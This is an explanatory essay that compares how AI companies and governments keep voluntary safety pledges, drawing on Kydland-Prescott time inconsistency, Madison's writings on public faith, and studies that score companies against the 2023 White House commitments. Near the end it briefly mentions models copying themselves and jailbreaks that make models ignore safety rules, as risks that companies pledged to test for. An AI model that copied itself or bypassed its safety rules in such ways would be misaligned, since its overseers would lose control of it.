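# Why AI companies keep or break voluntary safety commitments, compared with governments

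## What counts as a voluntary safety commitment, and when is it broken?

A voluntary safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by an AI company about its future conduct that no law required it to make. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time) have made many such promises. They have promised to red-team their models before release (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), to protect the models' weights (the files of learned numbers that a thief could copy and run), and to publish their test results. Some have also promised to stop training or releasing models if the risks become greater than their safeguards can handle.

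Governments asked companies for many of these pledges, and on the same occasions promised to cooperate, set risk thresholds and legislate. People who distrust company pledges usually want the state to step in, so it matters whether governments keep their promises more reliably than companies do. Comparing them requires establishing who promised what and what would count as breaking each promise.

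### Four kinds of promise

Some voluntary commitments are rules a company writes for itself, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in September 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), the company promised to pause training and deployment if its models' capabilities outran its safety controls, until the safeguards caught up. Other developers have since published similar documents. These are generally called safety frameworks, and no one outside the company is a party to them.

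Companies can also make voluntary safety commitments to a government. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, did so at the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight pledges, including red-teaming, securing model weights, watermarking AI-generated images and researching bias. The government gained no power to punish companies that fell short of them.

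A legal duty differs from a voluntary commitment because a state imposes it and can enforce it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes this as the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models.

Finally, a government can make a promise about its own conduct. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Because governments made this commitment, no company would be breaking it if the thresholds never appeared.

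Official language blurs these distinctions. The 2023 White House document says that companies "have a duty" to make their products safe before release, although no statute backed the pledges. On the same page, the Biden administration makes its own commitment to take executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI while the companies' pledges remained in place. In September 2026, six companies signed an AI safety accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), a phrase that describes a pledge.

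Even an executive order does not always create a legal duty for companies. Trump's June 2026 order set up a process for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. Because the order instructs government agencies, a company that joins is making a voluntary pledge.

Asking whether companies are less reliable than governments can mean comparing a company's pledge with either a law that binds the company or a government's own promise. The first comparison is mostly about enforcement, while the second is about who keeps their word when nobody can easily make them. A law does not settle the second comparison, because the legislature that passed it can repeal it.

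### Five outcomes

A company's promise may be kept, missed, openly revised, quietly allowed to lapse, or impossible to verify. These five outcomes separate cases that would be lumped together if we asked only whether the promise was broken.

A promise is *kept* when whoever made it did what they promised within the time allowed, and outsiders can see that they did. For example, Wang and colleagues found that for six of the eight White House pledges, at least one company's public documents covered every item they checked.

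A commitment is *missed* if it still stands when it comes due and whoever made it does not deliver. At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. If the report is right, those three had missed their commitment by then.

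A commitment is *openly revised* when whoever made it publicly changes or withdraws it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped the unconditional pause pledge.

*Quietly lapsed* covers promises that the promiser abandons without announcing it. This category is hard to apply because a company can delete a promise from its website and still keep it. In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed several of its 2023 White House pledges from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then stated that the company still intended to honour them, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. To call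 the pledges lapsed, one would need evidence that Anthropic had stopped doing what it promised, and outsiders rarely get that evidence for pledges such as sharing risk information with other companies and governments.

Probably the most common problem is that a commitment is *impossible to verify*. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Eleven of the 16 got zero for protecting model weights, which means that outsiders cannot tell whether those companies kept their promise, not that they broke it. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to disclose anything, and a company with excellent security may have sound reasons not to describe it.

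Governments can also prevent the public from checking whether a company has met a commitment, by keeping its terms secret. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote that the Trump administration had reportedly finalised the voluntary framework under its June order in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. In a coalition letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the president to release it.

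Whether a company has broken a commitment often depends on how the commitment was worded. The July 2023 pledges, where they mention particular models, apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company that released a slightly weaker model without red-teaming it would arguably not have broken its pledge. For the companies that signed in September 2023, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Many of the verbs are also vague, such as "work toward", "invest in" and "prioritize". Wang and colleagues had to break the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators because the text didn't specify what would satisfy them.

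The pledges are also vague about when they expire. The companies "intend" them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, but the text names no jurisdiction, so it is unclear whether a California statute would end a promise made in Washington.

A commitment is easier to check when it has a date. After a meeting with the signatories of the September 2026 accord, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An outsider can check on 1 January whether they did. The companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, which is a weaker commitment but still better than one with no date.

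### Is it a breach to use the amendment clause?

People argue most about open revision, because companies often reserve the right to revise their commitments. For example, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 (full text in AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Their strongest promise, in paragraph IV, is not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds the company has set. But the preamble allows their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as the science does, so long as they publish the change and their reasons. On a plain reading, a company that does so may revise even its promise in paragraph IV.

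The case for calling such a rewrite a breach depends on what people were led to expect. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed the promise not to deploy among its headline points. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the companies' commitments to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". If a department cites a pledge when asked about legislation, a later rewrite removes something the department was relying on.

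The defence is that the clause was in the public text, so nobody who read it can claim a promise that it did not contain. Anna Makanju of OpenAI, also in the British release, said her company was particularly glad to endorse the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, praised the flexibility. It was also practical, because companies that had to fix their tests and thresholds permanently in 2024, when the science was young, would either have chosen them badly or declined to sign.

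The defence seems right about the letter of the text, but it does not answer the complaint, because the company that the promise is supposed to restrain can also amend it. Rost makes this point about an earlier revision of Anthropic's policy, in May 2025, which outside observers described as a weakening, noting that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. (Rost's ratings of governance schemes are one analyst's judgement, but this observation does not depend on them.) The February 2026 revision drew the same split. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* criticised it as part of a trend of weakening safety commitments as profit incentives grow, while Tech Newsday described the dropped pledge as "binding", even though Anthropic could delete it.

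"Openly revised" is therefore best used as a description that doesn't assign or rule out blame. Judging blame also requires knowing who had relied on the promise and how close it was to taking effect when the company changed it. It also matters which promise changed. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists the Seoul commitments among those the company observes, so rewriting its own policy does not by itself cancel what it told the British and Korean governments.

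### Why an honest promise can still fail

Economists have an explanation besides the obvious one, bad faith, for why a promise is broken as soon as keeping it becomes a burden. They developed it for governments. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, so the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. People expect that protecting the houses will be sensible once they exist, so they build. The government then pays for the levees. Everyone has acted reasonably at each step, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to go back on its announcement.

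The general version has two periods. A policymaker wants to maximise S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are its policies in each period and x₁ and x₂ are what people do. People look ahead, so their first choice x₁ depends on the later policy π₂. Write X₁ and X₂ for the functions that give people's choices. The best plan made in advance then satisfies:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

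The last term, the one with the brackets, captures how the expected later policy shapes what people do now. A policymaker who decides afresh in the second period drops that term, because x₁ has already happened. Unless the term is zero, the policymaker will want to depart from the plan. (Confusingly, Kydland and Prescott give the name "consistent" to the policy that someone choosing afresh each time would follow, so the best plan is the inconsistent one.)

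This is called time inconsistency, which means that a party has good reason to make a promise now but will have good reason to break it when it falls due. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the pair's Nobel prize, stresses that the problem arises even when a government shares its citizens' aims and foresees every shock. Such a government still lacks a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

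For example, using invented numbers, an AI laboratory promises to delay a model if its safeguards are not ready, and gains 10 in goodwill from customers, staff and officials. When the delay falls due, the laboratory would lose 30 by waiting, because rivals are releasing their own models, and 12 in trust by breaking the promise. The goodwill it gained earlier no longer affects the choice, so it is 18 better off breaking the promise.

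A laboratory that was certain to face the delay would do better not to promise it. Even if it planned to break its word, it would gain 10 and lose 12, which would leave it 2 worse off. But the promise requires a delay only if the safeguards are not ready. If the chance of that is one in four, a laboratory that fully intends to wait expects to gain 10 and lose 7.5 (a quarter of 30), which leaves it 2.5 ahead. It can therefore make the promise in good faith, yet if the safeguards are not ready, it will be better off by 18 if it breaks its word, because it will lose 12 instead of 30.

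People who can do the same sum should discount the promise from the start, because it offers no protection in the one situation it was written for. The less they trust it, the further the loss from breaking it falls below 12. The promise is credible only if the laboratory would lose more by breaking it than by waiting. With the original figures, a penalty of more than 18 on top of the lost trust would be enough, because it would bring the loss from breaking the promise above 30. It would also be enough if rivals waited too and that reduced the loss from waiting to less than 12. A laboratory that needs people to believe it repeatedly may have more than 12 to lose in the first place.

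Kydland and Prescott's original theory fits AI companies only loosely. The government in their model breaks its promise for the general good, whereas an AI company does so for its own benefit. Their simple case also leaves out uncertainty, which is considerable in AI. A company that revises a pledge will usually cite new evidence, and may be right to. But to outsiders, a revision based on evidence looks much like one made because the company gains more by breaking the pledge than by keeping it, and requiring companies to publish their reasons does little to distinguish the two.

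### The main instruments

Two entries in the table fit more than one category. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary to sign, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet legal duties under the AI Act. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted them.

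| Date | Instrument | Kind | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Company pledge to a government | Eight pledges on testing, security and public trust |
| From September 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Company's own policy | Which capabilities count as dangerous, and what the company will do about them |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Government commitment | States agree to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI |
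| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company pledge to governments | Publish a safety framework; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code tied to a legal duty | A route to showing compliance with the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Legal duty | Transparency and incident reporting for frontier developers |
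| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Company pledge to a government | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight at six companies |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Company pledge | Ten principles for "responsible development" |

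## What did Madison say about private and public faith?

Nearly two centuries before Kydland and Prescott, James Madison tried to explain why American governments broke so many of their promises. Madison was a Virginian politician who did much to shape the US Constitution and later became president. He gave his explanation across a memorandum, five newspaper essays, a letter to Thomas Jefferson and a speech in Congress, all dating from April 1787 to February 1790.

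Madison thought that groups keep their word less reliably than individuals do, because a group's members share the blame for breaking it. He also thought that individuals keep their word largely because the law makes them. Both arguments apply to an AI company that makes a voluntary pledge, because the company is a group and no law makes it keep the pledge.

The phrase "public and private faith" comes from Madison's *The Federalist 10* (November 1787), where he reports that citizens who valued both were complaining about their state governments. He doesn't define the terms, but at the time private faith meant keeping promises and contracts between individuals, and public faith meant a state honoring its debts, treaties and other engagements. He concedes that people blamed governments for some troubles that had other causes, but he thinks only bad government can explain the growing "distrust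 of public engagements".

Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published the essays of *The Federalist* in New York. CSAC's *An Introduction to The Federalist* (2023), from a research centre on the American Constitution, describes them as primarily political documents, meant to convince New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Madison therefore had a motive to make the existing system look bad. However, he had already made many of the same arguments in *Vices of the Political System of the United States* (April 1787), a set of working notes that ends with an empty heading and that he let a colleague copy.

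### Broken promises in the 1780s

Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that joined the thirteen states before the Constitution, Congress could not tax anyone. Instead it sent each state a requisition, a request for its share of the money, which the states had promised to pay. Madison's list of vices begins with their failure to pay. They had failed both during the war and since the peace, and he thought the same would happen in any system made up of many independent authorities.

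Madison writes that every year at least one state had also violated a treaty, and that the treaty of peace with Britain and the treaties with France and Holland had each been broken. Foreign powers had so far been lenient, but he didn't expect that to last.

The states also interfered with promises between private people. They printed paper money, let debtors pay in instalments or hand over property instead of coin, and closed the courts to creditors. Someone who had lent silver might have to accept paper notes worth much less. Madison counted such laws as aggression against the other states because the citizens of one state, taken together, usually either owed money to the citizens of another or were owed money by them. A law that favoured debtors at home therefore took money from creditors in other states, who had no vote on it.

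In *The Federalist 44* (January 1788), Madison connects private and public faith. He argues that paper money had destroyed confidence "between man and man" as well as confidence in public councils. A state that releases people from their contracts damages private faith and also makes its own promises less credible. He adds that one such interference leads to another, because the effects of each seem to make the next necessary, and that well-informed speculators profit from every change at everyone else's expense. He therefore defends the Constitution's Contract Clause, which forbids any state to pass a "law impairing the obligation of contracts".

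### Why willing states still didn't pay

In the seventh item of "Vices", Madison explains why the requisitions failed. He argues that a law, by definition, needs a sanction, meaning a penalty for breaking it, just as a government needs the power to coerce. Congress had neither. The Articles looked like a constitution, but he thought they were only a treaty of friendship, commerce and alliance between sovereign states.

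He then explains why he thinks the drafters left out something so basic. They trusted the state legislatures to have enough justice, good faith, honour and sound policy to obey without the ordinary motives that make individuals obey the law. He charitably attributes this trust to inexperience and virtuous enthusiasm. But the states had met their obligations imperfectly even during the war, when danger partly substituted for a penalty, and he sees no reason to expect better in peacetime.

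Madison gives three reasons why states would not comply voluntarily. First, any general measure is harder on some states than others. Second, legislators who care most about their own state exaggerate this unfairness where it exists and suspect it where it doesn't, and politicians looking for popularity encourage them. Third, if the states don't trust each other to comply, none of them may do so, even if compliance is "the latent disposition of all".

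The last reason applies even if everyone is unselfish and honest. Game theorists would now call this an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the others do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common project succeeds only if all thirteen states pay. Each state gets 4 if the project succeeds, 2 if it keeps its money, and 0 if it pays and the project fails. A state should then pay only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all twelve others will. If it thinks each of the others is 90% likely to pay, independently of the rest, the chance that all twelve do is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so it keeps its money. The other states reason the same way, so nobody pays. For the chance to exceed 50%, each state would have to be more than 94% sure of every other.

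In the eighth item, Madison also notes that where the Union was only a league of sovereign powers, a breach of any article by any state released all the others from their obligations under the ordinary doctrine of compacts and allowed them to dissolve the Union. One state's failure to pay therefore gave the others a lawful excuse to stop paying, as well as more reason to doubt the rest.

Madison asks readers to imagine a state whose laws were only recommendations to its citizens, or whose counties could reconsider each law before carrying it out. Nobody would expect people to obey such laws, yet the acts of Congress depended on state legislatures in the same way.

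### Why shame weakens in a crowd

In the eleventh item of "Vices", Madison turns from broken engagements between states to unjust laws within them. He partly blames representatives, who seek office out of ambition or personal interest more often than for the public good, and who can disguise selfish measures well enough to win reelection. But he thinks the people themselves are the more fatal cause. Every society contains creditors and debtors, rich and poor, farmers and merchants, and in a republic whichever interests form the majority decide the law. He finds only three motives that could stop a majority from using that power unjustly: prudence, respect for character, and religion.

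By prudence, Madison means recognizing that one's own good depends on the lasting good of the community. This consideration ought to be decisive, but he writes that nations, like individuals, too often forget that honesty is the best policy. In terms of time inconsistency, people give too little weight to the later harm from breaking a commitment when doing so benefits them now.

Madison gives two arguments against relying on respect for character, or what we would call concern for reputation. First, he thinks the motive is too weak to prevent injustice even in individuals, and in a multitude it weakens further "in proportion to the number which is to share the praise or the blame". Second, reputation depends on public opinion, which within a society is the opinion of the majority, so the people being judged also set the standard. His example is Rhode Island, which had issued paper money.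 He doubts that an ordinary citizen there, or even a member of the assembly, ever cared how the policy would look in France or Holland, or even in Massachusetts. The policy served the interests of both, and they needed only local approval, the citizen from his neighbourhood and the assemblyman from the state.

Madison argues that religion is no better at restraining people. Members of assemblies act under oath, which he considers the strongest religious tie, yet they join without remorse in measures that their consciences would reject if each decided alone. Religious enthusiasm can grow stronger as it spreads through a crowd, but it is temporary, and it may lead people to oppress others instead of restraining them from doing so.

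Madison's argument about numbers assumes, without saying so, that adding members to a group spreads the blame for a broken promise but doesn't reduce what each member gains from breaking it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that breaking a promise earns each member 5 and brings blame worth 1,000 on the group, which the members share equally. In a council of ten, each member bears 100 in blame for a gain of 5, and votes to keep the promise. In an electorate of 1,000, each bears only 1, and votes to break it. The assumption fairly describes Rhode Island, where paper money lightened a man's debts however many other debtors there were. But if the members also have to divide a fixed gain, as the shareholders of a company do, each member's gain and blame shrink in proportion, and the size of the group makes no difference.

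Madison famously argued in *The Federalist 10* that larger numbers also have an advantage. He repeats that moral and religious motives lose their force as more people combine, which is when they are most needed. But a large republic contains so many different interests that any one of them struggles to assemble a majority, and dishonest people have trouble trusting each other enough to organise. A craze for paper money or for abolishing debts might take over one state without taking over the whole Union. "Vices" says that the people of a large republic are no less tempted to be unjust, but find it harder to act together. So conscience restrains a large group less than a small one, but a large group may also find it harder to break a promise. Modern theories of state commitment develop this idea.

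### Reputation and the need for a senate

If shame fades in large and changing bodies, one remedy is to give some power to a body that is small and lasting. *The Federalist* makes this case for the Senate in essays 62 and 63, whose authorship people have long disputed. Ballotpedia's *Federalist No. 62* still attributes that essay to either Hamilton or Madison. According to the editorial note to *The Federalist 63* (March 1788), both men claimed that essay, though scholars generally attribute it to Madison. The dispute matters little here, because Madison's "Vices" already makes essay 63's main point about reputation and also uses Rhode Island as an example.

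*The Federalist 62* (February 1788), published under Publius, a pen name shared by three authors, compares an inconstant nation with an inconstant person. Neighbours may pity a man who keeps changing his plans, but they won't tie their fortunes to his, and some will make money out of him. Nations treat each other the same way, but they have less benevolence than people do and less to restrain them from taking advantage. The essay attributes inconstancy mainly to turnover, because each state election replaced half of the representatives, and new members brought new opinions and new measures. Inconstancy also harms a nation at home, because no prudent merchant will invest in a business that the legislature may make unlawful before it gets going.

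In essay 63, Madison argues that a "numerous and changeable body" can never care enough about national character. A body can care enough if it is so small that each member feels a real share of the praise and blame, or if its members serve so long that they take personal pride in the community's reputation. Rhode Island's representatives, who faced election every six months, met neither condition. Madison thinks that if the state's laws had also needed the consent of a small and stable chamber, concern for national character alone would have prevented the disastrous ones.

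Madison also argues that frequent elections, which are meant to make representatives answerable, fail to do so when a policy takes years to show results. An assembly that sits for one year can pass only one or two of the many measures such a policy needs, so nobody can fairly hold it to account for the outcome, just as a landlord couldn't fairly blame a tenant with a one-year lease for not making improvements that take six years. Keeping a long-term promise is usually a policy of this kind.

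### Can a promise bind people who did not make it?

All of this assumes that a government's successors inherit its promises. When the Constitution replaced the Confederation, foreign creditors might have wondered whether they would still be repaid. Article VI therefore declares that the old debts are as valid under the Constitution as they were under the Confederation. In *Federalist, no. 43* (January 1788), Madison says the clause only states what was already true. He mocks the "pretended doctrine" that a change in the form of government magically dissolves a society's moral obligations.

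Jefferson argued to Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so a generation can bind only itself. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within nineteen years, and concluded that no act of a society should stay valid for longer than that. Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790) by distinguishing between constitutions, laws containing stipulations that the legislature can't revoke at will, and ordinary laws.

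The irrevocable stipulations include public debts, on which Madison thinks Jefferson is wrong in theory as well as in practice. He argues that the living have a natural title to the earth only in its natural state. They also enjoy the improvements the dead made to it, and those come with an obligation. A debt taken on to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born, and he suggests that the American war debt was mainly for posterity's benefit. Later generations can therefore owe repayment, as long as the burden is no greater than the benefit.

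Madison's objections to letting constitutions and ordinary laws expire are more practical. A constitution that expired every nineteen years would never gain the respect that comes with age, and it might lapse with nothing to replace it. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them, and property would lose value as the date approached. Madison's solution is tacit assent, which means that people who don't object to an existing law count as having accepted it. Without that, he points out, nobody could explain why a majority binds a minority, or why people who come of age have to obey laws they never voted for. Still, he likes Jefferson's idea as a warning against leaving unjust debts to later generations, and says he would be glad to see the nation adopt it in that spirit.

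### The quarrel over the war debt

A week after writing that letter, Madison proposed something his opponents called a breach of public faith. During the war, the United States had given certificates of debt to people who lent it money or served it. By 1790, according to the First Federal Congress Project's *Funding the National Debt*, most of the certificates had passed to other people, often for far less than their face value. Madison wanted to pay these later buyers the highest price the certificates had reached on the market and give the rest of the face value to the original holders. For a 20-shilling certificate whose price had peaked at 10, the buyer and the original holder would each get 10, so the plan would save the Treasury nothing.

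In a speech partly reprinted in *Excerpts on Public Credit* (2021), Madison rejected both simpler options. He said that paying nothing to the current certificate holders would be fatal to public credit and punish people who had trusted the public's promises. He also said that human nature recoiled at making the original holders the only victims. He admitted his compromise "will not do perfect justice", but claimed it would keep more of the public faith than any other plan before the House.

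Hamilton, as secretary of the treasury, had already argued against such schemes in his *First Report on Public Credit* (January 1790). The government had promised to pay the first holder or anyone to whom that holder transferred the certificate. A buyer therefore had the same claim as the seller, and paying him less would be a breach of contract. The buyer had also paid the market price and taken a real risk. Those who had sold out of need had a complaint, but it was against the government for failing to pay them on time. It would also be impossible to distinguish these sellers from those who had sold because they doubted the debt would be paid or had a better use for the money.

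Hamilton called the scheme "ruinous to public credit" and harmful even to the original holders. If a government may later decide that some buyers deserve less, buyers will pay less for its promises from the start, which hurts the next soldiers and suppliers who need to sell. Hamilton also cited Article VI and an address of April 1783, drafted by Madison, in which Congress had declined to distinguish between classes of creditor.

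In a speech in the House of Representatives' *Domestic Debt*, Smith of South Carolina called the plan an ex post facto law because it would punish buyers for purchases that Congress had authorised and encouraged. The House defeated the plan on 22 February by 36 votes to 13.

Hamilton had the better argument about credibility. Madison's plan rewrote existing contracts in favour of people who attracted more sympathy, which is close to what he had accused the states of doing. But he saw that a government that pays the current holders of its promises may still have failed the people to whom it first made them, and both groups can say that they relied on its word. Sheehan (2004), in *Madison v. Hamilton*, treats the two men's wider quarrel as one of principle, about how far public opinion should direct the government. On her reading, Madison wanted an educated public to take an active part in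 government, which tempers the low view of majorities he took in "Vices".

### What the courts contributed

Madison's evidence doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of sanctions. He compares individuals with states, but a merchant who failed to pay could lose his property in a lawsuit, while a state that ignored a requisition faced no penalty. Individuals therefore kept their promises partly because courts enforced them. The relief laws are evidence of this, because closing the courts would have done creditors little harm if debtors had paid mainly out of honour.

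Madison's remark about oaths comes closest to a fair test of whether acting in a group changes how people behave, because the oath stays the same and only the number of people acting together changes. But he offers the remark as common knowledge and names no assembly or vote. Rhode Island can't settle the question either, because it had a large electorate, very short terms and no outside penalty all at once.

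Madison also barely considers the case for debt relief. Hamilton, who opposed paper money, reported that cultivated land in most states had lost between 25% and 50% of its value since the Revolution. A farmer who had borrowed against his land before the decline might be unable to repay even by selling it, though he had done nothing dishonest. A legislature that gave him more time might be breaking faith with his creditor, or it might be responding to a disaster that neither borrower nor lender had foreseen.

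The US Supreme Court faced that choice in Home Building and Loan Association v. Blaisdell (1934). During the Depression, Minnesota passed a law that let courts give homeowners more time to buy back property after a foreclosure, as long as they paid a reasonable rent. The lender argued that the law impaired its contract. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four, reasoning that a state keeps the power to protect its people's vital interests in an emergency, and that every contract is subject to that power. Justice Sutherland dissented, arguing that the framers had written the Contract Clause to stop states from relieving debtors in hard times. He was probably right about the history, as *The Federalist 44* suggests. Since then, under the majority's reading, the clause has restrained states less than Madison expected.

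Even a constitutional promise depends on the people who interpret it. Madison partly saw this in *The Federalist 44*, where he writes that if Congress exceeded its powers, the remedy would lie with the executive and the courts, and in the last resort with voters. He thought abuses by Congress were more likely to be exposed than abuses by the states, because the state legislatures had their own reasons to watch Congress and raise the alarm, while no similar body watched the states.

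### Four tests for any promiser

Madison wrote about people and republics, not companies, but his reasons for doubting a promise don't depend on who makes it.

The number of people who share the blame for a breach matters most when each of them gains separately from it. A company with a small board and a famous chief executive looks more like the select body of essay 63 than like the voters of Rhode Island, which is some reason to expect it to keep its commitments. But this also depends on the few people in charge staying long enough, and caring enough about outside opinion, to feel that the company's reputation is their own.

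The comparison is less favorable to companies on sanctions. Madison was relatively confident in private promises, but people who broke them could be taken to court. A company whose voluntary safety pledge carries no penalty is in the position of a state deciding whether to pay a requisition, so Madison's confidence shouldn't be extended to it just because it is private.

Even a sincere promiser may break its promise if it doubts that others will keep theirs, a concern AI laboratories raise about their rivals. By Madison's reasoning, a promise that is only worth keeping if everyone keeps it needs some way to show who is complying or to penalize those who aren't, even when everyone has good intentions.

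Madison's letter to Jefferson helps distinguish promises that bind successors from those that don't. A public debt is a promise to particular people who have already given something in return, so the next government owes it too. An ordinary law lasts only until someone repeals it. Biden's executive order on AI was closer to an ordinary law, and his successor was free to rescind it. A safety framework that a company can amend is also like an ordinary law, since a new board, or the same board a year later, can rewrite it without owing anyone repayment.

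## How many of their safety pledges have AI companies kept?

Researchers have turned AI companies' pledges and policies into checklists and scored each company against them. None of the scores is a plain percentage of promises kept, but they show that companies differ widely. OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence for at least 80% of the items that one team drew from the 2023 White House commitments, while the average signatory had done so for about half. At least six of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments failed to publish a safety framework by the deadline.

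### Evidence on the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed study. They took 30 phrases from the text of the commitments and used each as an indicator. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it was doing what the phrase describes, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed.

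| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models, covering a list of named risks | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Share what they learn about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | Guard unreleased weights against theft, including theft by insiders | 3 | 17% or 23% |
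| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations and safety test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study and reduce harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

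One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. A company got the point only if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection passed because they made their teams' assessments part of the model launch process and authorised the teams to block malicious users. Anthropic failed because, although it had described safety work as a goal of the whole company, the researchers found no evidence of a trust and safety team with power of its own.

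Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, nearly a quarter, partly because the commitments were vague. The whole team settled those cases by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The mean was about 53%, although Wang and colleagues give it as 52%, 53% or 54% in different versions of the paper. The two figures for weight security come from a similar inconsistency, as the text includes Palantir among the 11 companies with no points, but the detailed tables give it all three. Either way, weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments.

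The average for watermarking is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models, such as Anthropic, automatically got all four points. But the eight companies that do make them still averaged 84%, so most of the relevant companies kept this pledge. Amazon, for example, says it watermarks every image and video that its Nova models generate, and it offers a tool to detect the marks.

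In the same scores, only nine of 112 combinations of company and pledge have full marks, meaning that the company could document every part of the pledge. This count leaves out watermarking and treats Palantir's security score as zero. Anthropic accounts for four of the nine and OpenAI for three. Outsiders could therefore rarely confirm that a company had kept a whole pledge.

### Which promises companies kept

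Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming for all the risks listed in the commitments. They were also the only two to share non-public information about their models with the US government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models. Anthropic gave the institute new models before and after release. Britain's institute was reportedly still waiting for early access from most developers in April 2024.

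Rewards for reporting flaws don't fit this commercial pattern. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on them, although a company that offers a bounty wants people to know about it. Silence is therefore better evidence of a missed pledge here than for the security of model weights, where a company may be hiding its precautions from thieves.

A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reached a similar conclusion less formally. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI labs, told the news site that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He said OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues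 gave OpenAI full marks for bounties at the end of 2024, so either the company had widened its programme by then or the two assessments applied different standards.

Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments name. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that the company ran no specific test for this but said it did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. That assessment is reasonable, but Meta had promised to test for self-copying specifically.

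The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% in Wang and colleagues' study, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. (Apple signed in July 2024 and had only five months, which may explain some of its low score.)

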